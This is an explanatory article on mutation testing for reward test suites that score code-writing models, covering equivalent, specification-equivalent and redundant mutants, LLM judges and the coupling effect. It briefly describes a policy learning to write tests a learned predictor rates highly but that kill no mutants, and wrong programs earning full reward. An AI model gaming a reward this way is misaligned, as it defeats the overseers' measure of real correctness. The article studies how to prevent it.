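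A tester can apply the same idea to a repository task by mutating only the lines that the gold patch changes, because the policy has to get those lines right. Limiting each line to one mutant is riskier. If the only mutant of the line that compares w with 10 reversed the comparison, the tests would kill it and the tester would never try the boundary. The tester also needs to check Google's rules for skipping code against the task statement, since an issue can be about a time limit or a log message.

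### Costs inside a training loop

Mutation testing takes even more computation when developers train a model to write tests and use mutants to score them. A hypothetical training run of 1,000 steps might score 64 new suites at each step. With 74 mutants per suite and 30 seconds per mutant, the scoring would take more than 39,000 machine-hours, or about four and a half years on one machine.

Running each new test only on the mutants that earlier tests did not kill reduces computation. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write tests one after another and credits each test only for the mutants it is the first to kill. Under such a rule, a trainer can skip dead mutants because killing them again adds no credit. The hardest mutants to kill must still be run against most or all of the tests, so this saves little computation when the suite is weak.

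*RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to predict test results instead of running the tests. The model reads a source file, its existing tests and one new test, then predicts whether the enlarged suite will run without errors, whether the new test will raise line coverage, and whether it will raise the share of mutants killed. The dataset contains 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go, labelled by running the tests and mutants, with separate projects for training and validation.

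Accuracy here is a weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The best version, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 0.69 over the three predictions. It scored highest on coverage, at 0.76, and lowest on the kill rate, at 0.63, up from 0.56 before fine-tuning. On tests that newer language models wrote for other projects, the kill-rate score was 0.58 for Go, 0.71 for Java and 0.59 for Python.

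The researchers also compared the predicted share of useful tests with the actual share. A useful test runs and raises coverage or the kill rate. The table gives the result for tests that GPT-5 wrote.

| Share of useful tests | Go | Java | Python | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured by running them | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Predicted by RM-RF | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The overall figures are close only because the model's underestimates for Go tests offset its overestimates for Java and Python tests. For tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model predicted an overall share of 0.27, but the measured share was 0.08.

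A 22-billion-parameter version made all its predictions in under three hours, while building and running everything took several days. Bruches and colleagues have not yet used the predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning. A policy trained on them could learn to write tests that the predictor rates highly but that kill no mutants, so a trainer would still need to run a random share of the tests on real mutants.

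## Mutants that no test can kill

Methods that save machine time still leave surviving mutants, some of which no test can kill. One example is mutant m1 of the fee function, which replaces w ≤ 10 with w < 10. The two conditions differ only at 10 kilograms, where both branches charge 5, so m1 always returns the same fee as the original function. Excluding m1 changes the original tests' score from 4 out of 6 to 4 out of 5.

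A tester who overlooks this will never see the suite reach 100%, however good it becomes. Writing a test for m1 is also wasted effort for a person or a language model, because any test that fails on m1 fails on the reference solution too.

### Why no general procedure can decide equivalence

The argument about m1 was easy because the function is short. Budd and Angluin (1982) showed that no procedure can settle the question for every program and every mutant. One way to see why is to suppose that such a procedure exists, take any two programs P and Q, and combine them:

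```
def combined(x):
    if 0 < 1:
        return P(x)
    return Q(x)
```

The condition 0 < 1 is always true, so the combined program returns whatever P returns. An ordinary mutation operator can change the condition to 0 > 1, which is always false, so the mutant returns whatever Q returns. The mutant is equivalent exactly when P and Q agree on every input. A procedure that recognized all equivalent mutants could therefore determine whether any two programs are equivalent.

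Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program M ever stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Let P return 0 for every whole number x. Let Q run M for x steps, then return 1 if M has stopped and 0 if it has not. P and Q agree on every x exactly when M never stops.

The proof doesn't rule out methods that work on many mutants. A tester can still show that a mutant is not equivalent by finding one input that gives different outputs. Proving equivalence is harder because it means showing that no such input exists. If a task allowed only parcels of 1 to 1,000 kilograms, a tester could run m1 on all 1,000 weights and be certain. But most tasks take text, lists or whole files as input, and the tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

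### How many survivors are equivalent, and what it costs to find out

Schuler and Zeller (2012), in *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants*, randomly sampled 20 surviving mutants from each of seven Java programs, considering only mutants on lines that the tests execute. To show that a survivor was not equivalent, they wrote a test that killed it. Otherwise they read the code until they were satisfied that the change could not affect the result.

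Of the 140 survivors, 63 (45%) were equivalent. The share ranged from 25% in AspectJ, an extension of Java, to 70% in the helper library Commons. It also depended on the mutation operator. Among mutants that changed a numerical constant, 56% were equivalent, compared with 30% of those that removed a method call.

Equivalent mutants made up only about 7% of all the mutants but a larger share of the survivors, because the tests had killed most of the others. Their share of the survivors rises as a suite improves. Suppose 74 of 1,000 mutants are equivalent and the suite misses another 90. Equivalent mutants are then 45% of the survivors. If new tests kill half of the 90, the share rises to 62%, and if they kill all 90, it rises to 100%.

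The figure can be well below 45%. In the comparison of generators described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that about 3% to 14% of the survivors they sampled were equivalent. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from 4% to 39% for all mutants, including those that tests kill.

Schuler and Zeller needed 14 minutes and 28 seconds on average to judge one survivor, and the slowest took 130 minutes. In the invented collection of 1,000 tasks with 74 mutants each, a mutation score of 80% would leave 14,800 survivors. Judging them all at the average pace would take about 3,570 hours of human work, nearly six times the machine time needed to run every mutant.

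People also misjudge whether a mutant is equivalent. *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, by Papadakis, Jia and colleagues, describes a 1980 experiment in which Acree gave testers 25 equivalent and 25 killable mutants. The testers were right about 80% of the time. They mistook an equivalent mutant for a killable one in 12% of cases and made the opposite mistake in 8%.

### Comparing compiled code

The quality of an automatic detector depends on its recall, the share of equivalent mutants it finds, and its precision, the share of flagged mutants that are equivalent. Low recall leaves more surviving mutants for people to read, but low precision is worse for a reward test suite because the tester discards mutants that would have revealed a gap.

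Papadakis and colleagues achieved perfect precision with a simple method. They compiled the reference program and each mutant, then compared the machine code. If the two files are identical, the programs must behave identically. An optimizing compiler removes calculations whose result the program never uses and rewrites different expressions into the same form, so a mutation that affects only such details disappears from the compiled code.

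To measure recall, they used 990 equivalent mutants that other researchers had identified by hand in 18 C programs. The comparison found 10% of them without optimization and about 30% with the compiler's standard optimizations. The rate with optimizations varied from 9% for an aircraft collision-avoidance program to 100% for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. On parts of six large open-source programs, the method flagged 9,551 of 129,161 mutants (7.4%). It took less than three seconds per mutant, nearly all of it for compiling.

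The method misses mutants like m1. The condition in m1 differs from the original, so a compiler would normally produce a different comparison. The two compiled files would be identical only if the compiler detected that both branches give the same result at 10 kilograms.

The method also depends on a compiler that optimizes heavily. *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations* (Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues, 2017) extended it to Java. Python's standard compiler does very little optimization, so for most reward tasks the comparison would detect little more than mutants that change only comments or formatting. The comparison is still worth running when a language model writes the mutants. Yu and colleagues give an example from the plotting library Matplotlib, in which the model's output described a break in the handling of grid lines, but its patch differed from the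 gold patch only by a missing comment.

Another approach is to avoid generating equivalent mutants. Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues examined mutants of Java programs by hand in *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (2024) and found that many of the equivalent ones follow simple patterns. For instance, a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one usually stops at the same point whether its condition is `i < n` or `i != n`. The researchers turned the patterns into rules and built them into the mutation tool Major, which then skips these mutants (UW PLSE, *Equivalent Mutant Suppression in Java Programs*, 2025).

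### Solving for an input that kills the mutant

Constraint solving attacks the question directly. The tester writes down what an input must satisfy to kill the mutant, and a solver looks for such an input. For m1, the conditions from the first section become two requirements on w. (Every run reaches the comparison, so reachability adds nothing.)

- Necessity: exactly one of w ≤ 10 and w < 10 is true, which happens only at w = 10.
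- Sufficiency: the two branches give different fees, so 5 ≠ 5 + 2(w − 10).

At w = 10 the second requirement becomes 5 ≠ 5, which is false. No input meets both requirements, so no input can kill m1. For m4, which replaces w ≤ 10 with w ≤ 11, necessity gives w = 11 and sufficiency gives 5 ≠ 7, which is true. The solver has shown that m4 is not equivalent and has found the missing test, w = 11.

Unlike comparing compiled code, this method can prove that m1 is equivalent to the original program. Offutt and Pan, whose work Papadakis and colleagues review, detected an average of 47% of equivalent mutants this way, in programs of at most 29 lines. Loops, text processing and calls to outside libraries quickly produce requirements that a solver can't handle, so the method suits short functions better than repository tasks.

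### Language models as detectors

*Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Tian, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with older detectors on 3,302 pairs of a Java method and its mutant. On average, the models improved the F1 score by 36% over the older detectors. Shu and colleagues (2026) extended this work with three newer models and 1,088 pairs in C.

Both studies used the models in several ways. The simplest was a prompt that asked a model whether two pieces of code always give the same output for the same input, and to answer only yes or no. In the second approach, a model converts each piece of code into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small classifier trained on labelled pairs decides whether the two are equivalent. The researchers either left the model unchanged or trained it together with the classifier, which is known as fine-tuning. They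 also fine-tuned some models to answer the prompt.

The published scores average the results for equivalent and non-equivalent mutants with equal weight, which makes them hard to interpret because a detector can do well on non-equivalent mutants just by flagging few mutants as equivalent. The averages can be converted back into counts using the totals for the Java test set, which contains 249 equivalent and 1,401 non-equivalent pairs.

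| Detector | Equivalent mutants found (of 249) | Non-equivalent mutants wrongly flagged (of 1,401) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled code, with the Java optimizer Soot | 68 (27%) | 332 |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | 105 (42%) | 56 |
| GPT-4, prompt only | 23 (9%) | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, prompt only | 88 (35%) | 187 |
| CodeT5+, unchanged, with a classifier | 128 (51%) | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned to answer the prompt | 136 (55%) | 10 |
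| UniXCoder, fine-tuned with a classifier | 160 (64%) | 9 |

The best model, UniXCoder, has a published F1 score of 86.6%, but it missed more than a third of the equivalent mutants. CodeT5+ found fewer of them but never labeled a non-equivalent mutant as equivalent, so a tester could safely use it to discard mutants automatically. GPT-4 with only a prompt labeled almost every mutant non-equivalent, and about half of the few it labeled equivalent were not.

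Most of the 332 errors in the first row come from the scoring. Some pairs did not compile, and Shu and colleagues counted each of these as a wrong answer. Identical programs that compile can't behave differently.

On the C set, a fine-tuned version of CodeT5+ found 438 of 453 equivalent mutants. It also wrongly flagged 11 of the 91 non-equivalent ones as equivalent, so a tester who trusted it would have discarded 12% of the useful mutants. The C set doesn't represent practice well, because 83% of its mutants are equivalent.

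The results may also overstate how well the trained detectors work. Shu and colleagues split the pairs at random rather than by program, so mutants of the same program appear in both the training and the test data. They did not test whether a detector does worse on a program it has not seen, as it may. They also leave open whether the results hold for Python.

The figures for prompted models are probably too low by now, because the study tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and no current frontier models.

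Shu and colleagues classified 129 wrong answers from the trained models. In 37, the model misjudged a rule of the language, usually the effect of an operator that changes a variable while reading it. For example, one C function calculates a distance and rounds it to a whole number. The mutant subtracts 1 before rounding, but the model called the two equivalent. In 33 cases the model misjudged which values satisfy both of two comparison operators, and in 32 it ignored something that earlier lines guarantee. In another 19, it failed to recognize equivalent pairs because doing so required arithmetic, for example to see that the surrounding code cancels out a change at a boundary. Mutant m1 belongs to this last group.

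### Mutants that differ from the reference solution and are still correct

All these methods treat the reference solution as the definition of correct behaviour. For a reward test suite this is too narrow, since the reference solution is only one of many programs that deserve the reward. The parcel task states that w is at least 1. Now consider another mutant, m7, which checks for a weight of 0:

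```
def fee(w):
    if w == 0:
        raise ValueError("weight must be at least 1")
    cost = 5
    if w > 10:
        cost = cost + 2 * (w - 10)
    return cost
```

The reference solution returns 5 for a weight of 0 and m7 raises an error, so the two programs are not equivalent. The test fee(0) = 5 kills m7. It also passes the reference check, under which a tester keeps a new test only if the reference solution passes it. But the task doesn't require a fee of 5 for a parcel that can't exist. With this test in the suite, a policy that writes a correct program with a sensible check that rejects a weight of 0 gets a reward of 0.

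Mutant m7 is specification-equivalent, meaning it behaves differently from the reference solution but still meets the task's requirements, so no test should kill it. Some specification-equivalent mutants, like m7, differ from the reference only on inputs that the task excludes. Others give a different output where the task allows several, such as a list in another order or a warning with different wording. The pandas test that requires one exact sentence kills mutants of this second kind.

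The three survivors of the two original tests call for different responses.

| Survivor | Where it differs from the reference | Does the task allow the difference? | Effect of a test that kills it |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | Nowhere | There is no difference | No such test exists |
| m4 | 11 kilograms | No, the fee must be 7 | Closes a gap in the suite |
| m7 | 0 kilograms | Yes, no parcel weighs 0 | Rejects correct programs |

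The mutation score doesn't distinguish between the last two. With m7 in the set there are six non-equivalent mutants, and the original tests kill four of them. Adding either fee(11) = 7 or fee(0) = 5 raises the score to 5 out of 6. One of these tests makes the reward more accurate and the other less accurate, so a tester who works only to increase the score has no reason to prefer the right one.

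### Why running the programs cannot settle it

Running two programs can show that they differ, as it does for m4 at 11 kilograms and for m7 at 0. More runs would only add more pairs of results to compare. The phrase "at least 1" in the task statement distinguishes the two cases, because it allows 11 and excludes 0, and that phrase is not part of either program.

A tester can sometimes turn such a phrase into something a computer can check. If the tester adds w ≥ 1 to the constraints for m7, the solver finds no input that kills it. A random input generator can respect the same limit. This works when the statement lists exact limits on its inputs and allows only one correct output. The issues in repository tasks are ordinary prose and often don't mention the case in question, so someone has to decide what a reasonable reader would expect.

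### Votes by language models

Yu and colleagues gave this decision to language models when they strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified. For each mutant they collected three judgments and took the majority. Every judge received the issue, the gold patch, the tests that came with it and the mutant. The prompt told the judge to list the differences between the two patches first and then to answer two questions with yes or no:

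- Relevance: does the mutant change behaviour that the issue is about?
- Validity: does the change alter the program's meaning in a way that could cause a bug?

The first question filters out many permitted differences. For example, if a mutant changes a parameter, the researchers prompt the judge to check whether the issue specifies the original value, explicitly or by implication. If the issue doesn't, they drop the mutant as irrelevant.

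The issue determines whether a surviving mutant is wrong. For example, the astronomy library Astropy reads a file format in which the word NO marks a missing value, and one issue requires the reader to accept the word in any mixture of upper and lower case. A mutant that accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No" passes all the existing tests, which use only the first two spellings. This mutant doesn't meet the requirement, so a test should kill it. If the issue had required only lower-case support, the same code would have been a correct solution.

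Yu and colleagues also used mutants that the judges had labelled equivalent. If such a mutant failed a test, they treated the test as too strict and had a model loosen it. This could never happen under the definition used so far, because an equivalent mutant passes every test that the reference solution passes. In practice, the judges' label therefore also covers specification-equivalent mutants, which makes it useful for finding false rejections.

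To check the judges, Yu and colleagues labelled 100 random mutants by hand and found that the majority vote agreed with them on 98. Given the sample size, the true rate of agreement is probably between 93% and 99%. The check covered only equivalence, though, and not the question of relevance, which removes many of the permitted differences. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 100 mutants were equivalent. If only a few were, a judge that never called a mutant equivalent would have agreed with the humans almost as often. When Yu and colleagues inspected the strengthened suites by hand, they still found tests tied to the gold patch in 53 of the 500 tasks.

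Voting helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong with probability

3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. If all three misread an ambiguous issue in the same way, the vote is wrong as often as a single judge. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 by default at every stage, so their three judges probably shared many of their blind spots. Judges from different developers might share fewer.

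A tester can also require all three judges to agree that a mutant violates the task before writing a test for it. If each judge errs independently 10% of the time, all three will mistake a permitted difference for a violation only 0.1% of the time. But the tester will miss 27% of the real faults, because one mistaken judge is enough to exclude a mutant. The better rule depends on which error does more harm. Missing a real fault may let wrong programs earn the reward, while testing for a permitted difference denies the reward to correct ones.

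## Redundant mutants and inflated scores

Redundant mutants usually make a mutation score too high, whereas equivalent mutants make it too low. A mutant is redundant if every test that kills some other mutant also kills it, so killing it adds to the score without requiring a stronger suite. The original parcel suite's 80% score comes entirely from fee(20) = 25, and only the survivor, m4, requires a better suite.

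### When one mutant subsumes another

Researchers call this relation subsumption. Parsai and Demeyer (2017), in *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin*, give two versions of it:

- True subsumption: every input that kills mutant A also kills mutant B.
- Dynamic subsumption: in a given set of tests, at least one test kills A, and every test that kills A also kills B.

True subsumption covers all possible inputs, and dynamic subsumption covers only the tests at hand.

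The condition that some test kills A excludes equivalent mutants. No input kills m1, so it is trivially true that every input that kills m1 also kills m4. Marcozzi, Bardin and colleagues (2017), in *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives*, call this degenerate subsumption. A tester who overlooked it would keep m1 and discard every useful mutant, so equivalent mutants need to be removed first.

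The fee function is simple enough to work out true subsumption for every whole weight from 1 kilogram up.

| Mutant | Change | Weights that kill it |
|---|---|---|
| m4 | w ≤ 10 becomes w ≤ 11 | 11 |
| m3 | 2(w − 10) becomes 2 + (w − 10) | Every weight above 10 except 12 |
| m5 | w − 10 becomes w + 10 | Every weight above 10 |
| m6 | w − 10 becomes w − 11 | Every weight above 10 |
| m2 | w ≤ 10 becomes w > 10 | Every weight except 10 |

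Mutant m3 happens to give the right fee at 12 kilograms because 2 · 2 = 2 + 2. Mutant m2 swaps the two branches, which give the same fee only at 10 kilograms. Mutant m5 always makes the surcharge 40 too high, and m6 always makes it 2 too low.

The weight 11 appears in every row, so a test at 11 kilograms kills every mutant. Any suite that kills m4 must include that test, so m4 subsumes the others. Removing the redundant mutants leaves a minimal set containing only m4. The two original tests score 80% on all killable mutants and 0% on the minimal set.

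Adding redundant mutants can raise the score further. If a tool made 20 more mutants that fee(20) kills, the same two tests would score 24 out of 25, or 96%, and still miss the boundary. *Less is more*, a post on the blog of the mutation tool PIT, warns that enabling more operators can raise a score in this way.

### Finding a minimal set in a kill matrix

For most programs a tester can't list every input that kills a mutant, but can work from a kill matrix:

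1. Set aside every mutant that no test kills.
2. If the same tests kill several mutants, keep one of them.
3. Compare the remaining mutants in pairs. Drop a mutant if the tests that kill it include all the tests that kill another.

Removing duplicates has to come first. Two mutants with the same killing tests subsume each other, so the third step alone would drop both.

Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing the Validity of Selective Mutation with Dominator Mutants*, give an example with ten mutants and four tests, t1 to t4. Grouping the mutants by the tests that kill them gives this table:

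| Killing tests | Mutants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | 2 | Keep one |
| t3 | 1 | Keep |
| t4 | 1 | Keep |
| t1 and t3 | 2 | Drop |
| t1 and t4 | 1 | Drop |
| All four | 2 | Drop |
| None | 1 | Set aside |

A suite containing only t1 kills 7 of the 9 killable mutants (78%) but only 1 of the 3 in the minimal set (33%).

Redundancy can distort a comparison between suites. In the same matrix, a suite with t3 and t4 also kills 7 of the 9 mutants, but it kills two of the three in the minimal set. If the tool had made one more mutant, a duplicate that only t1 kills, the suite with t1 would score 8 out of 10 and the suite with t3 and t4 would score 7. The ordinary score would then rank the weaker suite higher.

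The number of tests limits the size of a minimal set of mutants. In *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods*, Shin and Bae (2016) represent a mutant's results on n tests as a row of n zeros and ones, with a one for each test on which the mutant behaves differently from the original program. In a minimal set, the ones in a row can't include all the ones in another row. Sperner proved in 1928 that the largest collection with this property has n choose ⌊n/2⌋ rows, where ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down.

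To see why, consider all n! orders in which the tests could run. If exactly k tests kill a mutant, those tests come before all the others in k!(n − k)! of the orders. No order can do this for two mutants in the minimal set, because one mutant's killing tests would then include all of the other's. Each mutant therefore takes up its own share of the orders, equal to

k!(n − k)! / n! = 1 / (n choose k).

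The shares add up to at most 1. Since C(n, k) is largest when k = ⌊n/2⌋, each share is at least 1 / C(n, ⌊n/2⌋), so there can be at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) mutants.

A minimal mutant set can contain at most 3 mutants with three tests, 6 with four and 252 with ten. A typical MBPP task has three tests, so if the tester builds the kill matrix only from those, a score on the minimal set can take at most four values.

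### Why the suite's own tests are not enough

The three steps give a misleading result when applied to the two original parcel tests. Neither test kills m4, so the first step sets it aside as if it were equivalent. Only fee(20) kills m3, m5 and m6, so the second step keeps one of them, say m3. Because m3 subsumes m2, which both tests kill, the minimal set is m3 alone and the suite scores 100%.

The tester therefore needs a larger pool of tests than the suite being measured. For the parcel task, the pool could have one test for each weight from 1 to 100, with the reference solution supplying the expected fees. Kurtz and colleagues used 512 tests per program, which killed more than 99% of the non-equivalent mutants in an earlier check.

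With a small pool of tests, a tester can also infer subsumption relations that don't hold for all inputs. On the two parcel tests, m5 appears to subsume m3. However, a test at 12 kilograms kills m5 but not m3. With that test in the pool, the tester would correctly conclude that m3 subsumes m5.

*Generalized Mutant Subsumption* presents three definitions of subsumption, which differ in how they compare programs that crash or never finish, and shows that they can give different minimal sets of mutants. The reference check avoids part of this problem for reward test suites, because a tester doesn't keep a test on which the reference solution crashes.

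### How much redundancy researchers have found

Ammann, Delamaro and Offutt (2014), in *Establishing Theoretical Minimal Sets of Mutants*, developed the theory of minimal sets and warned that redundant mutants can inflate the score. Kurtz and colleagues then measured redundancy in seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines. Proteum generated an average of 4,850 mutants per program, including 809 that were counted as equivalent because none of the 512 tests killed them. The minimal sets averaged 41 mutants, or about 1% of the killable ones. The share ranged from 0.3% (20 of 5,821) to 3% (62 of 1,957).

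These figures may overstate the redundancy in a typical reward task. Proteum has 78 mutation operators and made about 13 mutants per line of code, whereas mutmut makes about 18 mutants for an entire HumanEval task.

The researchers next tested using only a few mutation operators. For each program, they found tests that killed every mutant made by a well-known set of operators from Offutt's group. Those tests killed more than 90% of all killable mutants in every program, but only 63% to 79% of the minimal set of mutants. They also searched 489,405 combinations of up to four operators and found none that did reliably well on all seven programs. Random sampling and statement deletion were about as effective as Offutt's set.

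This weakens the earlier evidence for methods that save compute by using fewer mutants. When a 10% sample of mutants closely reproduces the full score, part of the agreement may come from easy mutants that almost any test kills.

Redundancy also affects research that uses mutation scores to compare testing methods. Kurtz and colleagues cite *Threats to the validity of mutation-based test assessment* (Papadakis, Henard and colleagues, 2016) as a more rigorous study of larger, real-world programs that confirmed the mismatch between the two scores. According to Guimaraes et al. (2020), that study also found that redundant mutants could undermine the conclusions of 68% of recent research papers.

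However, redundant mutants add little to the work of writing tests. Kurtz and colleagues simulated a tester who picks a surviving mutant at random, adds a random test that kills it, removes every other mutant that the test kills, and repeats until none are left. Over 1,000 runs, the tester needed an average of 0.59 tests per mutant with only the minimal set of mutants. Adding 50 redundant mutants for each one in the set raised the average to 0.71, an increase of only 20%. Equivalent mutants, by contrast, add work in proportion to their number.

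### Predicting the minimal set before running anything

To find the redundant mutants, a tester has to run every mutant against every test and can't stop at the first failure. In the hypothetical collection of 1,000 tasks, this raises machine time from about 247 hours back to 617, and a larger pool of tests would take longer.

For some mutation operators, logic can replace part of this work. A comparison such as w > 10 has seven possible replacements: the other five comparison signs, always true and always false. Kurtz and colleagues cite a result by Kaminski and others that killing three of them is enough to kill the other four. This result is for weak mutation, and later work showed that it can fail when a test has to detect a difference in the output. Marcozzi and colleagues use a theorem prover to find equivalent, duplicate and subsumed mutants. Their tool removed up to 27% of the test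 requirements in C programs, but it covers only weak mutation and looks for redundancy only within a single block of code.

In *Cerebro*, Garg, Ojdanic and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict which mutants are subsuming, meaning that no other mutant subsumes them except their duplicates. The model is a neural network of the kind used for translation. Its input is the code around a mutation, with names and constants replaced by standard placeholders and a note marking the mutation's location and operator. It learns to copy this text and add a label stating whether the mutant is subsuming. The training labels come from programs whose mutants the researchers had already run.

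In tests on 48 C programs and 10 Java projects, Cerebro had a precision of 0.85, so about 85 of every 100 mutants it selected were subsuming. Its recall was 0.33, so it missed about two-thirds of the subsuming mutants.

Low recall matters less if the goal is to write tests, because a test for one mutant often kills others. In a simulation, tests written for Cerebro's selection killed about twice as many subsuming mutants as tests written for the same number of random mutants. In the C programs, 3.7% of the mutants that the simulated tester analysed were equivalent, compared with 55.6% under random selection. The tester also needed 91% fewer test runs.

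A score calculated only on Cerebro's selection would be less reliable, since the missing two-thirds might include the only mutant that reveals a gap in the tests. The results are limited to C and Java. The training labels come from dynamic subsumption, so the model can learn relations that hold only because the tests were incomplete.

A tester can also make less redundant mutants from the start. TestSuiteBench, for example, refines each mutant until few tests other than its target kill it. If two mutants are each killed by only one test, and those tests are different, neither mutant subsumes the other.

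### What a minimal set leaves out

Dropping subsumed mutants can discard useful information. Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Assertion Inferring Mutants* for tools that infer assertions, which are conditions that a program's results should always meet. Such a tool proposes many candidate assertions and discards any that the original program violates during its tests. It then discards any that hold for every mutant, because an assertion that never detects a fault is too weak.

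When the researchers used only subsuming mutants in the last step, they lost 48.53% of the assertions. For a function that returns the front element of a queue, the full set of mutants took 91 minutes to run and yielded 27 assertions, while the subsuming mutants took 2.5 minutes and yielded 5. One subsuming mutant violated only five valid assertions, compared with 21 for a mutant it subsumed.

The fee function shows why this happens. "The fee is never below 5" is a true and useful assertion. Mutant m2 violates it by charging −9 for 3 kilograms, but mutant m4 does not, because its only mistake is to charge 5 for 11 kilograms. A tool that used only m4 would discard the assertion as too weak.

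The same problem affects reward test suites that check only part of a result. Suppose a test checks only that fee(11) is greater than 5. It kills m4, which returns 5, but accepts m3, which returns 8, and m5, which returns 47. A suite with only this test would score 100% on the minimal set even though two of the five killable mutants survive. Mutant m4 subsumes the others only when every test checks the exact fee. If a suite has looser checks, the tester should include them in the pool of tests used to find the minimal set.

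The score on a minimal set also doesn't reflect whether a suite catches easy faults. An empty parcel suite and the original two-test suite both score 0% on m4, but the empty suite would also reward a policy that submitted m2, m3, m5 or m6. Zhang et al., who developed the ASSENT framework for comparing measures of test suites, found that the ordinary mutation score and the score on subsuming mutants were the best measures on real faults. A tester can calculate both scores from the same kill matrix.

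The minimal score also depends on the choice of mutants. Replacing w ≤ 10 with w = 10 gives a new mutant, m8, that charges the wrong fee only below 10 kilograms. No other mutant subsumes it, so the minimal set becomes m4 and m8. Since fee(3) kills m8, the original suite's minimal score rises from 0% to 50%. Mutant m8 is easy to kill but not redundant. Papadakis, Titcheu Chekam and Le Traon's *Mutant Quality Indicators* also separates these properties, listing hard-to-kill and subsuming mutants separately.

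Misclassifying a mutant also changes the score more on a minimal set. Mutant m7 differs from the reference solution only at a weight of 0, which it correctly rejects, so it should not count as faulty. If it is counted anyway and the pool includes a test at 0, no other mutant subsumes it, and it joins m4 in the minimal set. The improved suite, with tests at 3, 11 and 20 kilograms, then scores 83% on mutants m2 to m7 (5 out of 6) but only 50% on the minimal set (1 out of 2).

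## Why small artificial faults might stand in for real ones

Even after a tester removes equivalent and redundant mutants, the mutation score counts only planted faults, and many of the policy's own mistakes will match no mutant. The usual argument for trusting the score anyway goes back to the 1978 paper by DeMillo and colleagues and rests on two assumptions, one about programmers and one about tests.

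### Two premises and a conclusion

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) formalized the argument in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Let P be a program and Φ the set of all programs close to P.

1. The competent programmer hypothesis: if a competent programmer wrote P, then either P is correct or some program in Φ is.
2. Suppose P passes every test, and every program in Φ either behaves exactly like P or gives a different result on at least one test. Then no program in Φ that behaves differently from P can be correct, so P is.
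3. The set Φ is far too large to run, so the tester uses a small subset μ, the mutants, which are very close to P. The coupling effect is the claim that tests which distinguish P from everything in μ also distinguish it from everything in Φ.

DeMillo and colleagues treated the coupling effect as an empirical principle that nobody could prove. Researchers now usually state it as the claim that tests that detect all simple faults also detect a high percentage of complex ones.

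The argument applies in reverse to a reward test suite, because the tester mutates the reference solution instead of the policy's program. If the policy's wrong program is close to the reference solution, and the suite kills every non-equivalent mutant of the reference, the coupling effect implies the suite will probably reject the wrong program. A suite with a high mutation score should therefore catch most real faults.

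The word "coupling" covers several claims that need different evidence. The mutation coupling effect is the claim that tests which kill first-order mutants also kill most higher-order mutants. The general coupling effect is the same claim about simple and complex faults of any origin. For a reward, tests that kill mutants must also reject the mistakes that code authors really make, and only studies of real bugs can show whether they do.

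Budd and colleagues use a FORTRAN subroutine that sorts data into intervals to show how coupling can work. The program should read the number of intervals from the second entry of an array, but it reads the third, which holds the upper limit of the data. One mutant changes a different line, replacing a variable with 1 in a comparison. To kill it, a tester needs a data value above the upper limit but below 1, so the upper limit must be below 1. With that input, the faulty program sets the number of intervals to zero or less and then tries to use an array entry that does not exist. The test that kills the mutant therefore also exposes the real fault.

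### Killing every mutant can still leave a wrong program

Budd and colleagues proved the coupling effect for some very simple programs. One class is decision tables, in which each rule lists the yes/no answers it requires for certain conditions and the actions to take. Here Φ contains every consistent table with the same conditions and actions. Each mutant changes one rule to require a yes or a no for a condition it had ignored. If every rule has a distinct set of actions, and a few other assumptions hold, tests that kill all the mutants reject every program in Φ that isn't equivalent to P.

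The result fails without distinct actions. Their counterexample has four conditions and one action. Program P acts when conditions 1 and 3 have the same answer, and program Q acts when conditions 2 and 4 do. The tests are the eight inputs on which P and Q agree. These tests kill all the mutants of P because they exercise each of its rules with both possible answers to every condition the rule ignores. But Q also passes all eight and is wrong on the other eight possible inputs.

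Q is also only two small changes away from P. Written as code, P checks whether c1 == c3. Replacing only c1 with c2 gives a program that the tests reject, and so does replacing only c3 with c4. Making both replacements gives Q, which passes every test. A policy that wrote Q because it misread which conditions matter would get the full reward.

Experiments on ordinary mutants are much more favourable. In *Investigations of the Software Testing Coupling Effect* (1992), Offutt tested the mutation coupling effect by running tests written for first-order mutants on higher-order ones. According to Gopinath, Jensen and Groce in *The Theory of Composite Faults*, such tests killed up to 99% of all second-order mutants and 99% of a sample of third-order mutants in experiments by Offutt and by Lipton's group.

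The remaining 1% would amount to one or two surviving mutant pairs among the 153 possible in a typical HumanEval task. The experiments also combined mutants only with other mutants, so they can't show how complex faults written by people behave.

### How two faults cancel

Coupling fails through fault masking, in which one fault hides the effect of another on a tested input. Suppose the parcel service adds two rules: delivery to an island costs 3 more, and loyalty scheme members pay 3 less. The suite tests both rules with a single case, a 3-kilogram parcel that a member sends to an island.

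| Program | Fee for a member's 3 kg parcel to an island | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 5 + 3 − 3 = 5 | Pass |
| Island charge missing | 5 − 3 = 2 | Fail |
| Member discount missing | 5 + 3 = 8 | Fail |
| Both missing | 5 | Pass |

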